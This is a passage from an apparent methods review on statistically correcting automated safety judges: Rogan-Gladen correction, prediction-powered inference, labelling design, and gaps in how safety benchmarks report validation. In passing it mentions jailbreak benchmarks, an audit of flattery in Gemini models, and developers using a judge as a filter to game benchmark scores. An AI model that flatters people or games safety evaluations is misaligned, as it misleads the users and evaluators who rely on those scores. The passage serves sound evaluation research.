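The formula can also give a negative answer, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, points out. This happens when the share of responses the judge flags is lower than its false-alarm rate. At a specificity of 91%, the corrected rate in the worked example would be −1.2%. If a model gave harmful responses only 0.5% of the time and researchers estimated the specificity from 200 randomly sampled labels, the corrected rate would be negative about 40% of the time, even if they knew the sensitivity exactly. Lee and colleagues' software replaces negative values with zero, so a corrected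 rate of 0% may only mean that the specificity estimate was a little too low.

When an automated judge flags no defects, researchers can't put an upper limit on the true defect rate without human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, draws this conclusion about a test on which the judge reported none. This is right because the judge may be unable to detect the kind of failure that occurred. If researchers knew that it caught even 20% of such failures, zero flags in 10,000 responses would rule out a failure rate above about 0.15%.

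### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the flagged rate and from both error rates. Suppose the judge labels $M$ responses, and the human-labelled sample contains $N_1$ harmful and $N_0$ harmless ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{M} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{N_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{N_1}\right]$$

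In the worked example, with 7 harmful and 193 harmless responses in the sample, the standard error is 1.87 percentage points. About 91% of the variance comes from the specificity term. The sensitivity estimate is based on only the seven harmful responses, but it adds little to the total because the formula multiplies its variance by $\theta^2$, which is about 0.001.

The human labels alone have a standard error of 1.30 points, so the correction has made the estimate less precise. It has also widened the confidence interval. Lee and colleagues' method adds one success and one failure to each set of calibration counts, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. With the counts from the labelled sample, their 95% interval runs from 0% to 8.2%, which includes the judge's uncorrected 8%. Wilson's interval for the human labels alone runs from 1.7% to 7.0%.

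Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labels between harmful and harmless responses to get the shortest interval:

$$\frac{N_0}{N_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

For the worked example, this rule recommends 22 harmful and 178 harmless responses:

| Harmful and harmless responses in a sample of 200 | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 2.50 points |
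| 22 and 178 (the rule) | 1.90 points |
| 10 and 190 | 1.86 points |
| 7 and 193 (a typical random sample) | 1.87 points |

The rule is much better than an even split but slightly worse than drawing the sample at random. It uses the judge's flagged rate in place of the true rate, and here the flagged rate is more than twice as high. With the corrected rate of 3.5%, the rule gives the split of 10 and 190, which is close to ideal but hardly better than a random sample.

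Such a rule is also hard to follow, because researchers don't know which responses are harmful until people have labelled them. If 3.5% of responses are harmful, researchers would need to label about 630 randomly chosen responses to find 22 harmful ones. The rule is more useful to a team that already has labelled responses from earlier work.

### When people's labels are better on their own

Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected judge gives a more precise rate than the same number of human labels used directly. They assume that the judge can label an unlimited number of responses. If its sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, the correction helps only when the true rate lies between these limits:

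$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}}$$

The expression under the root is negative when $q$ is below 85.4%. At 85.4%, the correction neither helps nor hurts if exactly half the responses are harmful. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the correction helps when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. That range widens to about 6% to 94% at 95% accuracy, and to about 1% to 99% at 99% accuracy.

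Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, which also tests people's preferences, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. A judge may be more accurate about clear cases of harm than about which answer people will prefer, but harm is usually much rarer than a win in a contest between two models.

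When a harm is rare, correcting the judge's scores beats using human labels alone only if the judge's false-alarm rate is lower than the rate of harm. In the worked example, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 97.6%. GPT-6 Astra failed in about 21 of 10,000 prompt-injection attacks. At that rate, a judge with the same sensitivity could raise no more than about 15 false alarms per 10,000 harmless responses.

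The added noise can also make a ranking of models less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena over 100 random splits, using 10% of the human preferences for calibration. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores put all six models in the right order in 86% of the splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With Gemini 3 Flash, correction raised the share from 0% to 37%. With 40% of the preferences used for calibration, correction also improved the GPT-4.1 ranking, raising the share from 61% to 75%.

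### Prediction-powered inference

The newer method starts from the human estimate and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the draw. Suppose the random 200 had happened to contain 20 flagged responses (10%), and people had found 9 of the 200 harmful (4.5%). The judge flags only 8% of the full set, so this sample probably contains too many harmful responses, and the estimate should come down. Prediction-powered inference makes that adjustment. If $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that people call harmful and $p_s$ is the share that the judge flags, the estimate is:

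$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p - p_s)$$

The original method fixed the weight $\lambda$ at 1, which can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) proposed choosing the weight from the data, where a weight of 0 leaves the judge's scores out of the estimate.

To find the best weight, suppose the judge has labelled so many responses that $p$ is practically exact. Let $\sigma_y^2$ be the variance of the human labels, $\sigma_j^2$ the variance of the judge's verdicts and $c$ their covariance. With $N$ human-labelled responses, the variance of the estimate is:

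$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda c + \lambda^2\sigma_j^2}{N}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = c/\sigma_j^2$. Putting that weight back into the formula gives:

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{N}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The effective sample size is $N/(1-\rho^2)$, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the judge.

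In the worked example the best weight is 0.39, so the unlucky sample above would give an estimate of 3.7% instead of 4.5%. Because $\rho^2$ is about 0.33, the 200 labelled responses give the same precision as about 300 would without the judge, and the standard error falls from 1.30 to 1.07 points. With a weight of 1, the standard error would be 1.60 points, which is higher than the 1.30 points without the judge.

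For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned method amounts to taking the share of flagged responses that people called harmful in the labelled sample and applying it to all flagged responses, then doing the same for the responses the judge passed. Those shares were 37.5% and 0.54%, so the 800 flagged responses contribute 300 harmful ones and the 9,200 passed responses contribute 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision, which corrects for false flags but leaves out the harmful responses that the judge passed.

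*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large random samples no standard method can get a more precise rate from the same yes-or-no labels. Researchers can still get a more precise rate by changing how they choose which responses to label. The earlier sample of 100 flagged and 100 passed responses had a standard error of 0.78 points because it put more labels where the human answers varied most.

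When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and does better than chance, its precision limits the gain from using it, because $\rho^2$ can't exceed that precision. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags, so on those attacks the judge could have increased the effective sample by at most 28%, even if it had caught every harmful response.

In practice, the gain depends on the quality of the automated labels. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers from a few human-labelled pictures, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge's verdict. The effective sample was about 50% larger than the human-labelled one.

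Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. But each comparison used only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the simple formula, those votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The automated judges were weak, and using them apparently saved no human labelling.

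In the worked example, labelling the 100 extra responses would cost $40 in crowdworkers' wages if the responses were short, or about $6,700 if they were agent transcripts that specialists had to read. For short texts, it may be simpler to pay for the extra labels.

### Collecting labels for the correction

In September 2026, Arawjo released evalstats, a software package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. In the accompanying guidance, Arawjo insists that researchers choose the responses for human labelling at random. If people label the responses that look most interesting, the judge may make different errors on them than on the rest, which would make the correction wrong. When researchers compare several models on the same prompts, people should label every model's response to each selected prompt.

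Researchers also need to tune the judge on data separate from the labelled sample used for the correction. If they look at its mistakes on that sample and change its instructions to fix them, the judge will look more accurate there than it is on the other responses, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo says even informal adjustments break this rule. A team with 200 labels could use 50 to improve the judge and keep the other 150 for the correction.

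The most important advice is to apply the correction even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo shows why with 860 essays that students learning English wrote on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics. Six language models then scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human ones, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial". Yet in a standard test, the uncorrected scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

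Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random selections of essays for human scoring. Analysing the uncorrected scores would have produced the false finding every time, because those scores don't depend on which essays people scored. The corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of the selections.

Greater agreement doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because random error in a noisy judge's scores hides a small bias, while a consistent judge's bias can look like a real difference. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa did lower the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time.

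The judge saves more labelling when its scores agree more closely with human labels. Arawjo recommends using a judge if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and abandoning it below 0.2. The worked example's 0.33 falls in between. The saving also depends on how many responses have only a judge's verdict. With 30 human labels, 300 judge scores and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, using the judge is equivalent to adding only about 17 human labels.

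Arawjo's target of at least 30 human labels per model is too low for rare harms. At a true rate of 3.5%, a random sample of 30 responses would contain no harmful ones about a third of the time, and the correction then couldn't estimate how often the judge misses harm. A related problem occurs when the judge agrees with every human label in a small sample, because the method then assumes the judge makes no errors at all. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled sample, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing this. The fix is crude, but it prevents that assumption from resting on a few easy responses.

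### Reusing labels for another model

Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for every model. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. If that condition holds, a safety team that tests a new model every month could label responses once and use those labels to correct every later score.

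Prediction-powered inference and Rogan–Gladen use the same formula with different weights. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if the labelled sample comes from a different model, prediction-powered inference is unbiased only with a weight of $1/(q_0+q_1-1)$, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. In the worked example, this weight is 1.18.

Suppose researchers apply the 200 old labels to a second model without collecting any new ones. In one case, 10% of the second model's responses are harmful and the judge's error rates haven't changed, so it flags 13.5%. In another case, the true rate is still 3.5%, but the judge's specificity has fallen to 90% because the new model writes differently, so it flags 12.8%. The last two columns show what each method would report:

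| Method | Weight | Standard error for the original model | True rate 10%, same judge errors | True rate 3.5%, specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 0 | 1.30 points | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.39 | 1.07 points | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 1 | 1.60 points | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 1.87 points | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Only Rogan–Gladen gets the first case right, but it does worst in the second. The old human labels look accurate in the second case only because the true rate happened not to change. The tuned method, which is the most precise for the original model, is wrong in both cases.

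The second case seems at least as realistic, given the evidence that judges' errors vary with the model and the attack. The errors also vary with the type of harm. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 attempts to make models break their safety rules. The automated evaluator missed 11.4% of the successful attempts involving cyberattacks and 33% of those involving biology. Correcting both with one average sensitivity would make models look safer on biology than they are, and less safe on cyberattacks.

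*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that such differences can change which attack appears strongest. It adds that if an attack stops as soon as one judge reports success, that judge affects which responses a second judge receives. Labels from such an attack may therefore give a poor estimate of the judge's errors on an attack that always makes a fixed number of attempts.

Fiedler found a severe example in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of calibration labels for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction widened the resulting gap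 in scores.

Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Tuned prediction-powered inference put the right model first, by 14.9 points, but its interval started at 5.9, above the true difference.

Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model and checking whether the results differ. A clear difference rules out using shared labels, but shared labels can still mislead when no clear difference appears. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for this difference included zero, yet Rogan–Gladen with shared labels still showed Gemma significantly behind when the two models were practically equal.

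Small samples are also bad at detecting changes that matter. In the table above, a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% made a true harmful rate of 3.5% appear as 9.2%. Researchers would need about 430 harmless labelled responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. With that many labels for the new model, they could estimate its harmful rate directly, without the old labels.

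Reusing error rates is easier to defend when researchers can't label a random sample of what they want to measure, as long as they state their assumption that the rates still apply. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers by people and by AI systems. A language model judged whether the two comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. On a smaller labelled set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these figures in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their intervals allow for uncertainty in both error rates and for differences between papers. But the labelled set had no pairs of comments written only by people, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates apply to such pairs.

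### Sending uncertain responses to people

Some judges report how confident they are, so researchers may want to send people only the uncertain cases. This is a good way to fix individual labels, but it can leave the overall rate badly wrong. Suppose the judge in the worked example is unsure about 1,000 of the 10,000 responses:

| | Responses | Flagged by the judge | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
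| Judge unsure | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Judge confident | 9,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 350 |

If people label all 1,000 uncertain responses and researchers keep the judge's verdicts on the rest, the reported rate is (250 + 300) ÷ 10,000, or 5.5%. This takes five times as much labeling as the original sample, and the rate is still 2 points too high because nobody checked the confident verdicts.

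A better plan is to label some responses from both groups and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. If people label a random 100 from each group, each labeled uncertain response represents 10 responses and each labeled confident one represents 90. On average, the sample will contain about 25 harmful responses from the uncertain group and one from the confident group. That would suggest a harmful rate of 13% without weights, but the weighted estimate averages the correct 3.5%. Its standard error is 1.04 points, compared with 1.30 for a simple random sample of 200.

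The most precise split of 200 labels would put 137 in the confident group and only 63 in the uncertain one, because the confident group is nine times as large. The estimate still depends heavily on a few labels. With 100 labels in the confident group, each harmful response found adds 0.9 percentage points to the reported rate, and about a third of such samples would contain no harmful responses.

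Researchers can combine this weighting with the judge's verdicts. Let $m_i$ be the estimated probability that response $i$ is harmful, given the judge's verdict and confidence, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that researchers select it for human labelling. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labels the response and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the human label. Chen and colleagues give the formula behind this estimate, in which $M$ is now the total number of responses:

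$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - m_i)\right]$$

The first term uses the judge's score for every response. The second corrects that score where a person has checked the response, and gives the correction more weight if the response was unlikely to be selected for checking. Every response must have some chance of selection, because the human sample can't correct the judge's errors on responses that could never be selected.

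The same weights matter when researchers sample by verdict. *AI Security Leaderboard* drew 400 of its 600 examples with equal numbers of apparent successes and failures, so its evaluator's overall 89.0% agreement with people applies to that mixture, not to ordinary results. In the worked example, an unweighted sample of 100 flagged and 100 passed responses would give the judge 99% sensitivity and 61% specificity, instead of the 86% and 95% in the earlier random sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then turn the judge's 8% flag rate into −51%. Weighting each flagged response by 8 and each passed response by 92 brings the estimate back to 3.5%.

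## What validation studies report and leave out

To correct a judge's score, a reader needs to know how the researchers chose the responses that people labelled and how often the judge erred in each direction. Many researchers publish neither. *Who Annotates in NLP?*, by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, measures similar reporting gaps across 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025.

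Authors described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and gave the number of items for 86.0%. They disclosed much less about annotators' preparation for the work. They released usable instructions for 34.1% of tasks, gave annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% and reported training for 18.7%. The coding rules don't distinguish between stating that nobody was trained and not mentioning training, so the other 81.3% may include some tasks for which authors said there was no training.

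### How complete the reporting is

Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by dividing the number of details its authors reported by the number that applied. Ten details apply to every task, including recruitment, instructions, training and pay. Agreement and adjudication apply only to tasks with more than one annotator, and age, gender and three other facts about annotators' backgrounds apply only to subjective topics such as hate speech. All details have equal weight, so reporting the annotators' pay raises the score as much as explaining how disagreements were settled.

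Throughout the period, scores were lower for studies in which people evaluated a model's output than for those in which people built a dataset. The evaluation studies more often left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control. That is a bad sign for safety benchmarks, because checking a judge also means having people assess a model's output.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of the venues in the audit, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Average scores had been rising since 2018, but after a slight increase in 2022 they grew more slowly than before. Evaluations became much more common after 2022, but scores levelled off for both kinds of task, so the changing mix can't fully explain the slowdown. The checklist may still have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because the audit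 had no comparison group and NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021.

The rates also depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the language model that extracted the details from the papers. On the 72 tasks that people had labelled by hand, two people agreed on 79.2% of details, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585. The model agreed with the adjudicated labels on 79.9% of details, with an alpha of 0.606, and with individual people's labels on 74.8%. The average alpha between people is only moderate, and it includes a perfect 1.00 for political orientation, which none of the 72 tasks reported. Without that category, the average would be 0.57.

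Some rates are less reliable than others. For the release of instructions, alpha between people was only 0.33, and the model matched the adjudicated label on 72% of tasks. If all its errors were in the same direction, the 34.1% would be off by 28 percentage points. Agreement with the adjudicated label was even lower for recruitment, at 59%, but there the model had to choose between crowdworkers, authors and other groups, so it could choose the wrong group and still be right that the paper named one.

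The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation". They compared the results with a random sample from the same venues. Where the two differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 points and the largest was 18. The researchers warn that their rates may be too favourable, because authors who mention annotation in the abstract may also describe it more fully. The search could miss papers that check a safety judge in an appendix, because their abstracts may not mention annotators.

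### Four safety benchmarks

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots on 12,000 confidential prompts in *AILuminate* (2025). Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, extended that work to jailbreaks. *DailySafe* (2026) tests models in everyday conversations that include images. The table compares what these three teams and Meguimtsop and colleagues published about the human labels behind their judges:

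| | *AILuminate* | Maple and colleagues | Meguimtsop and colleagues | *DailySafe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample selection | Responses to practice prompts, method not given | 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models, method not given | 200 for each version of the request | Random |
| Items (N) | Not given | 859 | 1,000, of which 997 usable | 300 |
| Annotators per item (K) | 3 | 9 for 40 items, 1 for the rest | 3 | Not given |
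| What annotators could see | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Agreement between people | Not given | 0.88, coefficient not named | Fleiss' kappa 0.878 | Not given |
| Interval for agreement | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Agreement on the harmful class | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Adjudication | Majority vote | None for items with one annotator | Majority vote | Disagreements with the judge inspected again |
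| Judge errors | Many false alarms, no figure | Misses 16.4% of harmful, flags 37.9% of harmless | 9.2% disagreement, direction not given | 10.3% disagreement on safety, direction not given |

The second inspection in *DailySafe* could have inflated people's agreement with the judge. If they reread only the cases where they had disagreed with it, any change of mind could only raise agreement. For *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents, two students saw each verdict and were asked to "confirm or correct" it. They corrected fewer than 5%, but they may have confirmed some verdicts out of deference.

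Maple and colleagues give the clearest error rates, but these don't fit their main results. A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless responses and a larger share of harmful ones must flag at least 37.9% of any set. Yet this judge flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. The Rogan–Gladen correction would turn the 18.65% into −42%. Either the labelled responses were much harder to judge than the benchmark's own, or the 37.9% is a share of something else, such as the responses the judge flagged. Readers could tell which explanation is right if the researchers had published counts of the 859 responses by human label and judge's verdict.

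MLCommons keeps the models in its *AILuminate* judge confidential so that developers can't use the judge as a filter and earn a perfect score when their systems aren't perfectly safe. That is a good reason to withhold the judge's design, but not its error rates, which Maple and colleagues published for their own judge while withholding its design.

Of the smaller studies, some report their validation well in little space. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 100 responses that a judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, without seeing any automated labels or knowing which model had written each response. After adjudication, 112 were unsafe and 88 safe. The judge had missed 13 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged one safe response. Readers can therefore calculate that 99 of the 100 flags and 87 of the 100 passes were correct.

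Sensitivity in that sample was 88%, but the sample contained equal numbers of flags and passes. If the judge flagged only 10% of the full set, its sensitivity there would be about 46%, so readers also need the total number of flags. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models that handle several kinds of media, adjusts for this. Its researchers sampled by the judge's verdict and then reweighted the results, which raised one kappa from 0.61 to 0.67.

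An error rate can also mislead readers who don't know its denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect models' safety, reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge and explains this as missing one violation in ten. But the 9.6% is 26 misses out of all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The published precision implies that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of them. By the same calculation, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses, not the 3.7% in the paper.

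### A minimum report

At a minimum, a validation report should describe the full set, the sample, the annotators and what they could see, and give counts as well as percentages. It should also account for responses that annotators couldn't label. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models recognise medical urgency, one annotator marked 1 of 132 responses "unclear" and the other marked 15. The two agreed on 64.4% of responses if "unclear" counts as a disagreement, and on about 73% if those responses are left out.

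For the worked example, with a few details added, the report could read:

> The judge classified 10,000 responses and flagged 800. Its exact version, instructions and cut-off are in the appendix. The researchers drew 200 of the 10,000 at random, using a published seed, and used none of them to choose or adjust the judge. Two crowdworkers, who trained for ten minutes and earned $12 an hour, each labelled all 200 from the published instructions. They saw the prompt and the response, but not the model's name, the judge's verdict or each other's labels. A safety specialist, who also hadn't seen the verdicts, settled the 10 disagreements but did not review the other 190 responses.

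One table then gives the count for every combination of labels. The split of the disputed responses is invented, but the totals match those in earlier sections:

| A | B | Final label | Responses | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | 1 | 1 |
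| Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | 186 | 8 |

A reader can recalculate all the main figures from these rows:

| Figure | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| Agreement between A and B | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.95 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914) | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.71 |
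| Agreement on "harmful" | 8 of 18 labels | 44% | 21% to 71% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 6 of 7 | 86% | 49% to 97% |
| Judge's specificity | 183 of 193 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Judge's precision | 6 of 16 | 37.5% | 18% to 61% |

The interval for kappa comes from the usual large-sample formula, and the others come from Wilson's. At least one annotator called 14 responses harmful, and both called 4 of those harmful. Wilson's formula gives an interval for this share, $J = 4/14$. Agreement on "harmful" is $2J/(1+J)$, so applying this conversion to the limits for $J$ gives the limits for agreement.

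The report also gives the total number of flags, so a reader can correct the judge's 8% to 3.5%, as in the previous section.

The combined table also shows whether the judge's errors fall on the responses the annotators disagreed about, which separate tables for the annotators and the judge would not. The judge was wrong on 3 of the 10 disputed responses and on only 8 of the other 190. Eight of its 11 errors were therefore on responses that both annotators found harmless, so ambiguity is a weak explanation for most of them.

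If a paper has no room for a full table of judge and human verdicts, a few totals can be enough to reconstruct it. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that find bugs, the judge gave 334 positive verdicts out of 600, people gave 332, and the two agreed on 556. Both were therefore positive on (334 + 332 − 44) ÷ 2 = 311 cases. Subtraction then shows that only the judge was positive on 23, only people were positive on 21, and neither was positive on 245.

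### Releasing individual labels

Readers can't use counts to answer questions that a study's authors didn't think of. For example, some of the 200 responses may answer variants of the same request, which would make the interval for the harmful rate too narrow. A reader can check this only with a file that lists each response in its own row, with a code for its request. Other researchers can also use such a file to try a different voting rule, or to relabel only the responses that a new policy affects.

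Readers who have the individual labels can also find mistakes in the reported agreement. The first version of *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three main annotators. In the revised version, kappa calculated from the raters' actual scores averages only 0.21 across all pairs of raters. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes an AI system for brain-imaging research, was released with the complete graded sheet for 272 audited items and the random seed used to select them.

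Readers can sometimes identify annotators from a file of labels, especially when the team is small. The physicians who rated answers for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) also wrote the paper. They used their individual ratings to calculate reliability but published results only for the panel, so readers can't single out one physician's judgements. Larger projects can replace names and platform accounts with random codes, which still let readers see whether one annotator is stricter than the rest. Background details are riskier, because age, occupation and home region together may point to one person. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want studies of subjective tasks to report more of these details, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data they don't need.

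Hazardous content also limits what a study can publish. A file that pairs a working weapon recipe with the note "missed by the judge" would help both attackers and developers who want to game the benchmark. Maple and colleagues restrict the prompts, responses and human annotations to authorised auditors and researchers. They report that a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, but mention no outside review of the labels.

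Researchers can often publish the labels without the text, listing a code for each response, a broad type of harm, the annotators' labels and the judge's verdict. Readers can then recalculate the figures, but someone outside the team still has to read the responses, under controlled access, to check whether the labels are right. For the 200 short responses in the worked example, this would take one person a little over three hours.
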